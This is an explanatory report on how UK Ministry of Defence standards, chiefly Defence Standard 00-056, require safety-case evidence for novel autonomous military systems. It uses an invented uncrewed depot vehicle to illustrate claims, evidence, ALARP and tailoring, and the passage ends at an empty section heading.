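# Safety case evidence for novel autonomous military systems

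## What a safety case is and who relies on it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) records their use by railways, carmakers, nuclear operators, airlines, oil companies and makers of medical devices. The British Ministry of Defence (MOD) builds its safety rules around safety cases. *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), the MOD's policy on risk assessment, requires only a risk assessment and written procedures for simple, routine work. It requires a safety case when a system is so complex, novel, large or dangerous that a single assessment cannot show that the risks are under control.

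A military system that chooses some of its own actions and has not yet entered service will usually need a safety case. Safety cases are hardest to write for this kind of system because much of the evidence engineers normally offer for safety is a record of past use.

### Claim, argument and evidence

In an invented example, an uncrewed vehicle carries stores around a fenced army depot at 5 metres per second, roughly the speed of a cyclist. It must stop for people walking about the depot. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the guide to safety cases for British military aircraft, includes a three-column layout that suits this vehicle just as well.

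| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stops before it hits a person in its path | It notices the person early enough, it brakes in time, and it brakes if its equipment fails | Proof of the three claims below |
| It notices a person at 15 metres or more | The sensor picked out a human-sized dummy at that distance in all the conditions found at the depot | Records of trial runs by day, by night and in rain |
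| It stops within 6.7 metres | The brakes perform as calculated with a full load on wet ground | Stopping-distance calculation and brake tests |
| It brakes if the sensor or computer goes dead | The brakes need power to stay off, so a loss of power or signal applies them | Analysis of the brake circuit |

The 6.7 metres comes from the usual formula for stopping distance, *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 2.5 metres before the brakes act and another 4.2 metres before it stops, which leaves more than 8 metres to spare.

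Suppose the depot doubles the speed limit. The stopping distance rises to 21.7 metres but the sensor's range is still only 15 metres, so the main claim is false even though every trial report is as accurate as before. A similar problem arises if the army moves the vehicle to a training area where soldiers lie down in long grass, because the dummies in the trials stood up. This is why the definition ties safety to a use and an environment. Tim Kelly, the University of York researcher whose work the Military Aviation Authority draws on most, held that nobody can argue for a system's safety without considering the context of its use.

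Kelly also gave the standard explanation of why a safety case needs both argument and evidence. According to the manual, he holds that argument without evidence is "unfounded" and evidence without argument is "unexplained". If a maker writes that the sensor detects people in time but attaches no evidence, the reader has only the maker's word for it. A maker who hands over four hundred trial reports with no argument leaves the reader to work out what the vehicle weighed, how fast it was going, and whether 15 metres is a lot or a little.

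In practice, people tend to neglect the argument. The Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases were too often just places to keep documents. It also warns against the "apologetic" safety case, in which a team builds the best argument it can from the documents it already has, when it should start with the claim and work out what evidence the claim needs. A team with a new system and very little evidence will be more tempted than most to argue from what it has.

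Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, compared a safety case to a legal case. Unlike a defendant, who is presumed innocent, a system is not presumed safe, so its sponsors have to prove that it is.

For a complicated system, the full argument and evidence can run to thousands of documents, so officials mostly read a safety case report, which summarises the case at one point in the project.

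### Four kinds of evidence

The Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment buyers, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), allows factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information in a safety case. Four categories cover nearly all of what contractors submit.

Analytical evidence comes from reasoning about the design. For the depot vehicle it might be a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event ("the brakes stay off") and works back through every combination of broken parts that could cause it. Test evidence comes from running the system or its parts, as in the runs towards a dummy. Historical evidence is the record of earlier use, such as ten years of defect reports on the same brake unit in an ordinary army lorry. Qualitative evidence is anything not expressed as a measured rate or probability, such as the minutes of a meeting where drivers, mechanics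 and depot staff reviewed the list of hazards and judged it complete.

The categories of evidence depend on each other. A fault tree can show which parts must fail together, but to calculate a probability from it the engineer needs failure rates for the parts, which usually come from past use. A shortage of history therefore weakens the analysis too. History from one system also doesn't automatically apply to another. The Ministry of Defence expects a contractor who relies on past use to show that it applies to the updated system. The lorry's defect reports, for example, provide little evidence about a brake that a computer now applies several hundred times a day.

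The same guidance calls for a safety case report before users try the system out and another before it enters service. Trials produce test evidence, but they also put people near the machine, so the maker needs some evidence before it can safely collect more. Because a novel system has no history to draw on, that first evidence has to come from analysis, laboratory tests and expert judgement.

### How safe is safe enough

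British safety law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", not to eliminate all risk. The MOD usually expresses the same idea as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk is ALARP when the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. A measure whose burden only somewhat outweighs its benefit may therefore still be compulsory.

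If a radar costing £3,000 per vehicle would halve the number of people the depot vehicle fails to notice, its maker would struggle to argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A guard walking in front of every vehicle would cut the risk further, but would add a salary per vehicle and remove most of the reason for buying it. The comparison requires an estimate of how much risk each measure removes, which may be little more than a guess for a machine without an operating record.

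A risk can be ALARP and still be high. The Ministry of Defence therefore also asks whether the risk is tolerable, meaning worth taking for the benefit. Its policy divides risks into three bands. Risks in the lowest band are so small that they need no detailed argument. The department may run risks in the middle band if the benefit justifies them and further reduction is impracticable or grossly disproportionate. It cannot justify risks in the top band except in exceptional circumstances, such as actual or imminent combat or saving a life. The boundaries between the bands can move, and what is tolerable may differ between peace and war.

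Ministry of Defence documents are inconsistent about whether tolerating a risk means accepting it. JSP 815 glosses "tolerated" as "accepted". A footnote in the *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026), published on the same day, states that "tolerable" does *not* mean "acceptable" and refers instead to society's willingness to live with a risk for the sake of some benefit. The difference is probably small for a commander making a decision, since somebody has to decide either way that the benefit is worth the danger.

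A safety case concerns accidents. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, 2023) defines an accident as an event that causes *unintended* harm to a person. By this definition, a missile that kills the soldiers its crew aimed at has not caused an accident. The law of armed conflict determines whether the crew acted lawfully, and a faultless safety record would not show that they did. Equally, a lawful weapon is unsafe if it is liable to explode in its magazine.

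Autonomy makes the two questions overlap more. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a soldier and kills him, nobody intended his death, so it seems to fit the definition of an accident. A lawyer might separately ask whether the commander should have used such a weapon there. Evidence about how often the weapon misidentifies people would bear on both questions, but answering one would not settle the other.

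### Who writes, who decides and who checks

The contractor that supplies the system writes most of the safety case. It analyses the design, runs tests and keeps an information set, which is all the safety-related data from which the safety case draws its evidence. But under Defence Standard 00-056, only an accountable person, a named Ministry of Defence (MOD) official or commander with the authority to accept a risk to life, may judge that a risk is ALARP and tolerable. One accountable person typically answers for buying the system and another for operating it, and the second must consider whether the first one's safety case fits what the unit plans to do. In military aviation and some other dangerous activities, the people who answer for operations are called duty holders. Under the MOD's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026), those in control of an activity may also pause or stop it once a risk is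 no longer ALARP and tolerable.

This division of labour departs a little from the original idea. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster that killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform, described safety cases as a way for the operator to demonstrate the safety of its activities *to itself*. An oil company both runs the platform and writes the case. In defence, the contractor knows the design, the armed forces know the use, and the person who accepts the risk relies on an argument somebody else wrote.

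The MOD may appoint an independent safety auditor from an outside organisation to examine the safety work and judge whether its results are correct and fit for purpose. The contractor also has its own auditor, whose main job is to confirm that the company followed its safety plan. The regulator above individual projects is the Defence Safety Authority, which writes the safety regulations, checks compliance and investigates accidents. The Military Aviation Authority acts on its behalf for aircraft.

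The regulator is part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), which therefore both creates the risk and regulates it. To keep these roles separate, the MOD places the Authority outside the chain that manages safety policy. But the separation is limited. According to the MOD, the head of the Authority acts on the Defence Secretary's behalf through the Permanent Secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, who is also accountable for the safety management system that the Authority oversees.

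### From prescribed methods to goals

A prescriptive standard specifies which analyses the engineer must run, how to write the software and how much to test, whereas a goal-based standard specifies what the engineer must show and leaves the method open. Under a prescriptive standard, the contractor knows what to price and an inspector can check the work against a list. The weakness is that following the prescribed methods does not in itself show that the system is safe. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observed in *Software Safety Arguments* that under most software standards, developers showed a program to be fit for use mainly by appealing to the standard itself, with tests and other evidence in support. That is reasonable where long experience connects the method with safe results. A new technology has no such record, and methods drawn up for older machines may miss its dangers.

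General British safety law consisted largely of piecemeal rules, each written after an accident, until the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 replaced them with general duties. Defence standards made a similar change three decades later. The Ministry of Defence issued interim standards on safety management (00-56) and safety-related software (00-55) in April 1991, and replaced them with *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996) and *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997). In *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards*, McDermid (2003) outlined proposals to rework 00-56, prompted partly by industry's experience of using the standards. The third issue of 00-56 was an interim standard dated December 2004. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, described it as a move away from mandatory processes towards safety cases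 with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. The new approach gave suppliers more freedom, especially with off-the-shelf components, but Hamilton expected both suppliers and buyers to need new skills. The fourth issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), was no longer interim and called for an argument in proportion to the system's risk, its complexity and "the unfamiliarity of the circumstances involved".

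The maker of a novel system does not have to follow a method unsuited to the system. But there is no agreed list of required evidence, so the maker has to persuade someone that the evidence is enough.

### What makes an autonomous system novel

An autonomous system chooses and carries out some of its actions without a person directing each one. A novel system is one whose technology, use or environment is unfamiliar, so little past experience applies to it. A system can have one property without the other. A ship's autopilot is autonomous because it makes its own steering corrections, but it isn't novel, since sailors have used autopilots for decades, while a new explosive is novel but not autonomous. Safety cases are hardest to make for systems that are both, and the depot vehicle shows why.

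A novel system's technology may fail in ways that nobody has seen. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to consider such failures, but this is difficult because engineers list possible failures largely from memory of earlier ones. The department also recognises that formal training in a new technology may not exist yet, and lets contractors rely more on skills from related fields. In those cases, expert judgement is a weaker substitute for missing data.

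A careful team could list most of what the vehicle will meet in a depot, but not on a battlefield, where it will meet smoke, rubble, livestock, people carrying other people, and an enemy trying to confuse it. No set of trials covers all the combinations, so the argument has to include reasons to believe that the combinations tested adequately represent the untested ones.

In conventional software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that make the vehicle stop for a person. A machine learning component has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusted until the output matched a collection of example images. The Ministry of Defence accepts that a contractor may be unable to trace a safety requirement through to software of this kind, and asks for an alternative argument. The last row of the table above covers a sensor that goes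 dead, but not a working sensor whose software mistakes a crouching man for a bush, so that the brakes stay off even though nothing has broken. The department also notes that autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly by design, so each surprise needs analysis to establish whether it is harmless or is counter-evidence, meaning evidence that a safety claim may be false.

Finally, the system keeps changing. A contractor might revise the vehicle's software every few weeks, but the trial reports describe only the version that was tested. Unless somebody can argue that the old results still hold, each revision leaves less of the record usable as evidence. Collecting new operating history also takes planning. The Ministry of Defence points out that when a system operates far from any person, it may not be obvious where an incident has happened, or whether one has happened at all. The contractor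 then depends on automatic logging, which has to be designed into the vehicle before it leaves the factory.

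## Defence Standard 00-056: what the contractor must show

The contract sets out what safety evidence the maker of the depot vehicle must provide. Most of these demands come from Defence Standard 00-056, which binds a company only if the Ministry of Defence (MOD) writes it into the contract. Part 1 contains the requirements and Part 2 contains guidance on meeting them. The current versions appear to be Issue 8 of Part 1 and Issue 6 of Part 2, both dated 14 October 2023. The MOD revises its standards by new issue or by amendment, so a bidder has to check which version applies to the contract.

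The standard places duties only on contractors. The MOD's own duties come from legislation and from policies such as JSP 815. A contractor that complies with every clause must still obey the law and cannot claim Crown immunity from prosecution.

Each contract defines a scope of supply, which is what the company delivers, and a scope of analysis, which is what it must examine for safety. The two often differ. The vehicle's maker might have to analyse a radio network that another firm supplies, or might deliver the whole vehicle while a separate company analyses how it fits into the depot. If neither contract covers what happens when the radio drops out, neither company has to produce evidence about it.

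### From "should" to "shall"

The main change in Issue 8 was from "should" to "shall", which the Ministry of Defence made to avoid "commercial ambiguity". In the standard, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks an objectively verifiable requirement. The contractor may depart from a requirement only through tailoring, which means agreeing changes to the standard for a particular contract.

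The choice between "should" and "shall" in a clause affects bids. Suppose a clause says the vehicle's maker "should" provide diverse evidence. One bidder includes a second set of trials in its price, while a rival treats the clause as advice, leaves the trials out and wins on price. If the MOD later insists on the trials, the winner can ask for more money. If the clause says "shall", both bidders have to price the trials or openly request an exemption.

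The MOD left a few sentences in Defence Standard 00-056 as recommendations when they should have been obligations. Clause 9.4.3 obliges the contractor to record evidence that the system meets each safety requirement, but any requirement without such evidence only "should be highlighted" and justified, which is a recommendation by the MOD's own definition. This has little effect because other clauses oblige the contractor to deal with shortfalls in the safety case and its reports.

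### What tailoring can remove

Only the Ministry of Defence (MOD) may tailor the standard, although a contractor can propose changes before signing the contract. Under its guidance, the MOD can accept another method that meets the same requirement, accept partial compliance, waive a clause, or add one. Waivers are often harmless. For example, a company whose contract ends at delivery does not need the clauses on analysing in-service data.

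Part 2 includes a matrix that marks each clause as mandatory, partially tailorable or tailorable. These are the ratings of the clauses that matter most for evidence:

| Clause | What the contractor must do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1.7 | Consider previously unseen failure modes in novel technology | Tailorable |
| 9.7.13 | Estimate the likelihood of failures qualitatively where numbers are impracticable | Tailorable |
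| 9.8.2 | Justify qualitative estimates of risk and get the MOD's agreement to them | Tailorable |
| 9.10.2 | Do engineering work capable of detecting counter-evidence | Partially tailorable |
| 10.2.2 | Make a compelling, comprehensible and valid case | Partially tailorable |
| 10.2.9 | Provide objective evidence where practicable | Tailorable |
| 10.2.10 | Provide diverse evidence | Tailorable |
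| 10.2.11 | Show that arguments and evidence are sound, comprehensive and trustworthy | Tailorable |
| 10.3.3 | Give a rationale for operating despite gaps in the evidence | Mandatory |

The MOD may tailor even the "mandatory" clauses if it has a robust reason. The table rates two clauses "partially tailorable", and the MOD's stated reason for both is that it may hire a third party to do the work, so somebody still has to do it.

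The MOD can, however, remove the clauses on the quality of evidence. In principle, it could buy the vehicle under a contract that requires a safety case but not objective or diverse evidence. A contractor who wants to remove further clauses must show that neither safety nor the evidence for it will suffer, while the MOD's own removals need only be "justifiable". The MOD also recommends tailoring the standard for urgent operational needs, when teams have the least time to gather evidence.

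If clause 9.1.7, on unseen failure modes, were waived, a separate mandatory clause would still require the contractor to analyse every technology in the system in enough detail to cover all credible causes of an accident. But without clause 9.1.7, the contractor could argue that a failure nobody has ever seen is not a credible one.

### What counts as good evidence

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) does not define "compelling", "comprehensible" or "valid". In ordinary English, a case is valid if its conclusion follows from its evidence, comprehensible if its readers can follow it, and compelling if it ought to persuade them. A case can pass one test and fail another. The depot vehicle's table of claims is easy to follow, but it stops being valid when the depot doubles the speed limit. A thousand-page proof about the vehicle's software might be valid but incomprehensible to the official who has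 to rely on it. The MOD recommends a single safety case where possible, because a divided one can be harder to follow, but warns that a single case can grow too large to understand.

"Objective" has no definition either. A natural reading is that someone else can check the evidence without having to trust the person who produced it. On that reading, a maker that could have measured the stopping distance should not offer a driver's opinion that the brakes feel strong. The words "where practicable" leave room for opinion on matters nobody can measure, such as whether a list of hazards is complete.

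The MOD says it wants diverse evidence so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument. Suppose a simulation and a track trial would each miss a certain defect one time in ten. If their failures are independent, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. But if both use standing figures, and the defect is that the sensor fails to detect people who are lying down, both will miss it every time. Two reports from different departments can therefore provide no more evidence than one. Similarly, a backup pump gives little protection against a power cut if it shares the main pump's power supply.

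Clause 10.2.11 applies to the arguments as well as the evidence. Whether a trial report is trustworthy depends on facts that may not appear in its results, such as which software version the vehicle was running and whether the team left out any bad runs. "Comprehensive" is the hardest requirement to meet for an autonomous system, because no set of trials covers everything the system will encounter on a battlefield.

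### Looking for evidence against the system

Clause 9.10.2 calls for engineering work that is *capable* of detecting counter-evidence, because a test that the vehicle cannot fail provides no support for its safety. Four hundred runs at a standing dummy could show that the sensor misses standing people, but not that it misses crouching ones, however carefully the team records the runs. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) also asks contractors to name, in the safety management plan, the most effective methods for showing that the system meets, or fails to meet, each requirement. The plan covers all the safety work under the contract, and the MOD must agree to it before that work begins.

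Counter-evidence can come from accidents, near misses, engineering reviews or a change in where people use the system. If it first appears as an accident in service, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) treats that as a possible sign that the earlier safety work was inadequate. The MOD's guidance on the standard says the safety case report should include evidence that someone has challenged the argument and looked for reasons to doubt it. In SMP12, its procedure for buyers, the MOD tells its own project teams to keep trying to refute the safety case throughout the system's life. If they succeed, they may have to gather more evidence, change the system or withdraw it from service.

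The contractor does most of the searching for counter-evidence, but it gets paid when the MOD accepts the system. The clause sets no standard for how thorough the search must be. A careful company and a complacent one could both report finding no counter-evidence, and only a reader who studied their methods could tell the reports apart.

### When there are no numbers

A contractor with no operating record often cannot quantify how likely a failure is. In that case, clause 9.7.13 requires it to use a qualitative estimate, such as "remote" or "occasional". Clause 9.8.2 is stricter about the overall risk of an accident. The contractor must justify the estimate, base it on a reasonable worst case and get the MOD's agreement. The contractor must also record its data, assumptions and judgements so that someone else could reconstruct the estimate.

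Numerical safety targets are hard to prove even for familiar systems, so these clauses are not just a concession to novel ones. *Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), a Ministry of Defence (MOD) procedure for project teams, suggests targets such as the probability of death per operating hour, but states that demonstrating such a target is "not generally practicable", either during development or over a project's lifetime. The target still shows the designer what level of safety the MOD expects and gives the safety case a benchmark.

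For parts that perform a safety function, such as the vehicle's emergency brake, the contractor must set either a target probability of failure or a required level of design integrity, the MOD's term for the rigour of the development process. For software, the contractor usually cites how carefully the developers worked, which does not by itself show that the product is safe.

### Operating despite gaps

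A contractor can have gaps in its evidence and still comply with the standard. Under clause 10.3.3, the safety case report must give a rationale for operating the system anyway and describe how to reduce the remaining risk. If the contractor has no rationale, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) expects it to raise the problem so that the accountable person and the safety committee can help. The safety committee brings together the contractor, the MOD and others with a stake in the system's safety.

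For the depot vehicle, one gap might be that nobody has tested the sensor in snow. The project could ban the vehicle from running in snow, but the Ministry of Defence has project teams ask how people will learn of such a restriction, how anyone will enforce it, whether it creates new hazards, and whether several restrictions might interact. The vehicle may have no way to detect snow, so a supervisor has to decide when to stop it. Soldiers may then carry the stores by hand across an icy yard. If another restriction bans the vehicle from the yard's only covered route, the supervisor may have nowhere safe to send it when snow begins to fall.

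The contractor should also state what would happen if the unit ignored each restriction, because a commander may have a strong military reason to do so. "In snow, the sensor may not detect a person until the vehicle is too close to stop" is more useful to that commander than "Do not operate in snow".

A safety case can also conclude that the system is not safe enough. The MOD accepts this as a valid outcome and leaves the decision about using the system to the duty holder. If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable measure has been taken, it goes up to two-star level, the rank of a major general, and any agreement to run the risk must be in writing.

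### Records, suppliers and people

The standard also sets duties that make the evidence possible to check, the most important of which concerns the information set. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) requires it to be full enough for others to review and *repeat* all the safety-related design and analysis work. For a brake calculation, that means keeping the inputs and the formula. For software that learned from a million images, it presumably means keeping the images, the labels, the settings and every version of the result. The MOD recognises that large, fast-changing data sets present "particular challenges" and urges contractors to discuss access to them early. It lets contractors raise the issue of very high storage costs, but describes the information set as something a company would produce anyway. That may be true for brakes, but keeping old training data would be a new burden for a software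 company that normally overwrites it.

The contractor must also be able to trace each safety requirement back to the hazard it came from and forward to the evidence that the system meets it. The hazard log, a running record of every known hazard, its causes and its controls, provides the link. If an engineer later wants to shorten the sensor's range to save power, the trace should lead them to the claim that the vehicle detects people at 15 metres.

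The main contractor is also responsible for its suppliers' work. It must pass the relevant requirements down the supply chain, audit the work and include the suppliers' evidence in the safety case. This can be difficult if the vehicle's vision software comes from a firm that treats its training data as a trade secret. The contractor must tell the MOD as early as possible about any unavoidable limits on an auditor's access, and the usual remedy is a confidentiality agreement. *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, by Inge, Gardner and Brooking, describes 00-056 as designed mainly for dealings between a buyer and one main supplier. It cites IEC 63187, an international standard then in draft, as a better fit for longer supply chains. Inge helps to write that standard and once chaired the MOD committee that reviews 00-056.

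People who do safety work must be competent, and the contractor must keep evidence of their competence and update it when staff change. If the MOD appoints an independent safety auditor, the contractor must give the auditor reasonable access to the information set. The MOD rates that clause as mandatory.

The information set may be very large, so the contractor writes three summaries for different readers. The safety case report goes to the people accountable for buying the system. The information set safety summary describes the system's failure modes, limits and assumptions for whoever connects it to other equipment. The command summary gives a commander the essentials, including help with decisions if the unit has to use the system outside its design limits. For example, a commander moving the vehicle to the training area should learn from this summary that nobody has tested the sensor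 on soldiers lying in grass.

The contractor can keep the full safety case unless the contract requires its delivery to the MOD. If the MOD doesn't have it, this becomes a problem when the MOD wants another company to support the system. Evidence is also hard to obtain after a sale, as the MOD discovered when it bought Chinook Mk 3 helicopters without the software evidence.

### The minimum list

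In SMP12, the Ministry of Defence lists what a safety case should show as a minimum. The list uses the term "derived requirement" for one that comes out of design or analysis. "Notice a person at 15 metres" is a derived requirement, because it follows from "do not hit people". The safety case should provide evidence that:

1. The system meets all its safety requirements, or adequate measures make up for any it fails.
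2. Those requirements are valid, meaning that they come from thorough analysis and match the system as built.
3. The assessment suits the equipment and the level of risk.
4. Each derived requirement has a traceable source.
5. The derived requirements are sufficient to satisfy the ones they came from.
6. The organisation has run its safety management system as it said it would.
7. People in key roles had the right competence.
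8. The project complies with the relevant laws, regulations, standards and MOD policy.
9. The project meets all the safety requirements in its contract.

The list does not specify how much evidence any item needs. It also depends heavily on the second item, hazard identification. If nobody thinks of a hazard, nobody writes a requirement for it, and every existing requirement can still have perfect evidence and a perfect trace. For example, if the vehicle's makers never consider that a soldier's reflective vest might dazzle the sensor, they could satisfy the other eight items on paper without testing the sensor against one. For an ordinary lorry, past accidents would have revealed most such hazards.

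### What the standard says about new technology

The Ministry of Defence put one clause about novel failures, 9.1.7, into the standard and dealt with autonomy and machine learning only in explanatory notes. This affects what it can enforce, because the standard marks requirements with "shall" and the notes are there to help contractors meet them. Yet some notes use "must", which the standard does not define. Under one note, contractors "must" provide alternative arguments where they cannot trace requirements into machine learning software. A lawyer could argue either way about whether this is binding, and Issue 8 was meant to remove this kind of commercial ambiguity.

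In its notes, the MOD suggests closer monitoring and more frequent analysis so that engineers notice failures they could not predict early on. It lets contractors use emerging standards from other fields, such as a car standard for an aircraft, even if those standards don't fully cover its requirements, but the contractor has to identify the differences and plan how to resolve them. The contractor also has to watch for changes in the law during development that would affect the vehicle's use.

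Where a learned component makes direct tracing impossible, the contractor must preserve the intent of the requirement and explain its approach in the safety management plan. The purpose is to keep the hazard log valid. An entry that lists "vehicle fails to notice person" as under control, for example, needs justification. The contractor could trace the requirement to the images used to train the software and to tests on images not used in training. A companion standard, Defence Standard 00-055, gives more detailed rules on software.

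A learned sensor may also pass uncertain information to other equipment. It might report a 70 per cent chance that the shape ahead is a person, and another company's brake controller then has to determine whether 70 per cent is enough to stop. The MOD advises relying more on the command summary in such cases. That seems inadequate here, because the commander cannot intervene between the sensor and the brake. The duty on both companies to record and reconcile their assumptions about the interface would help more.

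The MOD also suggests that the contractor seek outside advice when no formal training exists and it relies on skills from related technologies. Even so, an expert in conventional braking software may not know how an image classifier tends to fail.

The note on unexpected behaviour requires contractors to classify it as either designed behaviour or counter-evidence, but some behaviour is both. For example, a vehicle designed to back away from obstacles might reverse into a mechanic. The software would have worked as intended, but the result would still be unsafe. A contractor who stopped investigating after finding that the vehicle had behaved as designed would miss the hazard. Clause 9.1.6 covers this case better than the note, because it requires contractors to consider the undesired effects of *normal* functions.

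Traditional hazard analysis is weak for autonomous systems because it starts from component failures. The MOD therefore allows alternatives such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions. An engineer using STPA might start from "the controller does not brake when a person is ahead" and ask what could cause that, whether or not a component has failed. MOD guidance describes such approaches as useful for complex systems whose failures depend on one another in ways that are hard to see.

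### Why the contractor cannot declare a risk ALARP

The standard reserves this judgement for an accountable person largely because the supplier may not know how the equipment will be used. In its guidance, the Ministry of Defence gives the example of a commercial winch. The supplier knows how much the winch can lift and that it can jam or trap hands, but may not know whether a ship will use it to take on stores at sea or to launch a lifeboat. A guard might be sensible in both cases, but the number of people at risk and the consequences of a slower launch would be very different.

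The depot vehicle's maker has the same problem. It knows that a better radar costs £3,000 and roughly how many more people the radar would detect, but the MOD knows how many soldiers cross the yard, how urgently they need the stores and what else the money could buy. The MOD says that only the duty holder can weigh a system's military benefit against its risks. The contractor also has an obvious interest in a finding that its product needs no further work.

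The contractor must still reduce risk, even though another person is accountable for the final judgement on it. It must try to remove each hazard before settling for controlling it, and put engineering controls ahead of procedures and protective clothing. For a vehicle, a separate fenced lane would rank above a warning sign. The contractor must record the reasons for its choices and supply the evidence on which the accountable person will decide. It also has its own legal duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires anyone who designs or supplies equipment for use at work to make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable and to arrange the necessary testing. The contractor can breach that duty even though it does not make the final judgement on the risk.

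In SMP12, the Ministry of Defence requires any accountable official who decides against independent specialist advice to justify the decision in writing, with evidence. If specialists keep raising the same concern and the official keeps dismissing it, more senior staff must endorse the decision.

### No threshold for "compelling"

The standard's greatest weakness is that it does not specify how much evidence is enough. It sets no minimum number of trials, no required level of confidence and no test for when a case becomes compelling. Inge and colleagues, two of whom work for the MOD's procurement organisation, acknowledge that this flexibility creates ambiguity, which can lead to inefficiency. They report long safety cases for minor equipment that poses very little hazard, while accident investigations keep finding problems that the safety cases of complex systems had overlooked. Consultants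 often write the case after the design is finished, with little access to the engineers. Inge and colleagues also cite criticism from Haddon-Cave and the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that people who write safety cases tend to assume the system is safe and look for evidence to support that assumption.

Vague requirements also favour the cheaper bidder. If one company plans 4,000 trial runs and another plans 400, both can promise a compelling safety case. The second bid will cost less, and the MOD may not discover the difference in quality until after it has signed the contract.

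The main argument for this approach is that any fixed threshold would be wrong for some systems. The Ministry of Defence points out that prescriptive standards fit new technology poorly, and that a company which has complied with one has little reason to look for further improvements. Four thousand runs at the same dummy in the same sunshine would satisfy a rule that set a minimum number of runs, but they would be weaker evidence than 400 varied ones. Nobody has operated a machine like the depot vehicle for long enough to know what the right number would be.

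But the department also concedes that prescription has advantages. Detailed rules need less expertise to apply and are easier to write into a contract. They are also "less susceptible to corruption by programme or resource considerations", meaning that they are harder to relax when a project is short of time or money. Goal-based rules depend on competent and independent judges, who are scarce when the technology is new. Inge and colleagues describe competent safety engineers as a limited resource even for ordinary systems.

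The Ministry of Defence has some partial remedies. Under SMP12, the project, the contractor and any regulators agree how rigorous the argument needs to be, and the project takes expert advice on when to stop analysing. The ministry also has its teams compare the safety cases of large, complex systems with a model of an ideal one, which helps them find gaps but does not show whether the evidence is sufficient. It may ask bidders for a draft safety case report so that it can compare the evidence they intend to produce.

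A particular contract could still set a threshold, although the case against a universal one is convincing. The standard already requires the contractor to agree its criteria for evaluating risk and to choose its methods in the safety management plan. The MOD and the vehicle's maker could use that plan to settle which conditions the trials must cover, how many runs each needs and which results would defeat the claim that the vehicle stops for people. They would still be exercising judgement, but before either of them knew the results.

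## How much weight each type of evidence carries

The current version of Defence Standard 00-056 sets no threshold for a compelling case, but the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has told contractors when they need more evidence and which kinds it prefers. Much of this guidance dates from the standard's fourth issue, published in 2007.

### More evidence for greater risk and less familiarity

Clause 11.3.1 of Issue 4 required "compelling evidence" that a system met its safety requirements. The Ministry of Defence wanted the quantity and quality of that evidence to match the system's potential risk (the risk without any safety measures), its complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. The maker of the depot vehicle would therefore need evidence in proportion to the harm a runaway vehicle could do. Good brakes would not reduce the evidence required, because the maker would have to prove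 that the brakes are good.

Clause 11.3.1.1 applied the same idea to individual safety measures, so the contractor had to provide more evidence for measures that removed more risk. A safety case might assume that a fence keeps 99 of every 100 pedestrians out of the vehicle's path. If the fence turns out to be useless, the vehicle will meet a hundred times as many pedestrians as assumed. If a warning light that was assumed to prevent one accident in ten turns out to be useless, accidents will be only about 11 per cent more frequent than assumed. The fence therefore needs far more evidence than the light, even though both are simple.

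Evans and Kelly (2008), in *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4 and Civil Standards*, treated proportionate evidence as one of Issue 4's four key principles and examined how far civil standards for aircraft and industrial electronics matched those principles. In their abstract, they tie the level of evidence to risk and complexity but do not mention unfamiliarity, which matters most for a system with no record of use.

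The UK Ministry of Defence gave more attention to unfamiliarity in *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems Part 2* (2007), the guidance volume of Issue 4. The ministry advised contractors to scale a safety case to uncertainty as well as risk, and divided systems into four groups according to whether the problem and the solution were familiar.

| | Familiar problem | Unfamiliar problem |
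|---|---|---|
| Familiar solution | No great depth of analysis, as with a ship's stability certificate | Mainly analysis of the problem, as with commercial equipment from another field |
| Unfamiliar solution | A justification of the new solution in its context, as when a machine takes over a manual task | Much more detailed analysis and argument, with deeper evidence |

The depot vehicle is an unfamiliar solution to a familiar problem, because soldiers have long moved stores around depots. Its maker can learn from decades of experience where people walk, when the yard is busy and what tends to fall off a pallet. The maker mainly has to show that a computer can do the driver's job safely. If the army sends the same vehicle to a battlefield, the problem becomes unfamiliar too.

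It would be safer to call a problem familiar only if the designers can specify and test what the system has to cope with. A quartermaster with twenty years' experience of moving stores under fire would call the problem familiar, but much of what the quartermaster knows is habit, such as slowing down when a village street is oddly empty, and nobody has written it down in a form an engineer could test. A contractor who wanted a smaller safety case could cite that experience to claim the easier category.

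The grid shows which systems need more evidence but not how much more. MODUK described acceptance of the safety case as "the ultimate test" of whether the evidence was adequate. This is circular for a contractor planning its work, since it learns that it had enough evidence only when the ministry accepts the case. The ministry advised keeping in touch with the duty holder and the regulators throughout the project so that the decision would not come as a surprise.

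### Analysis or tests?

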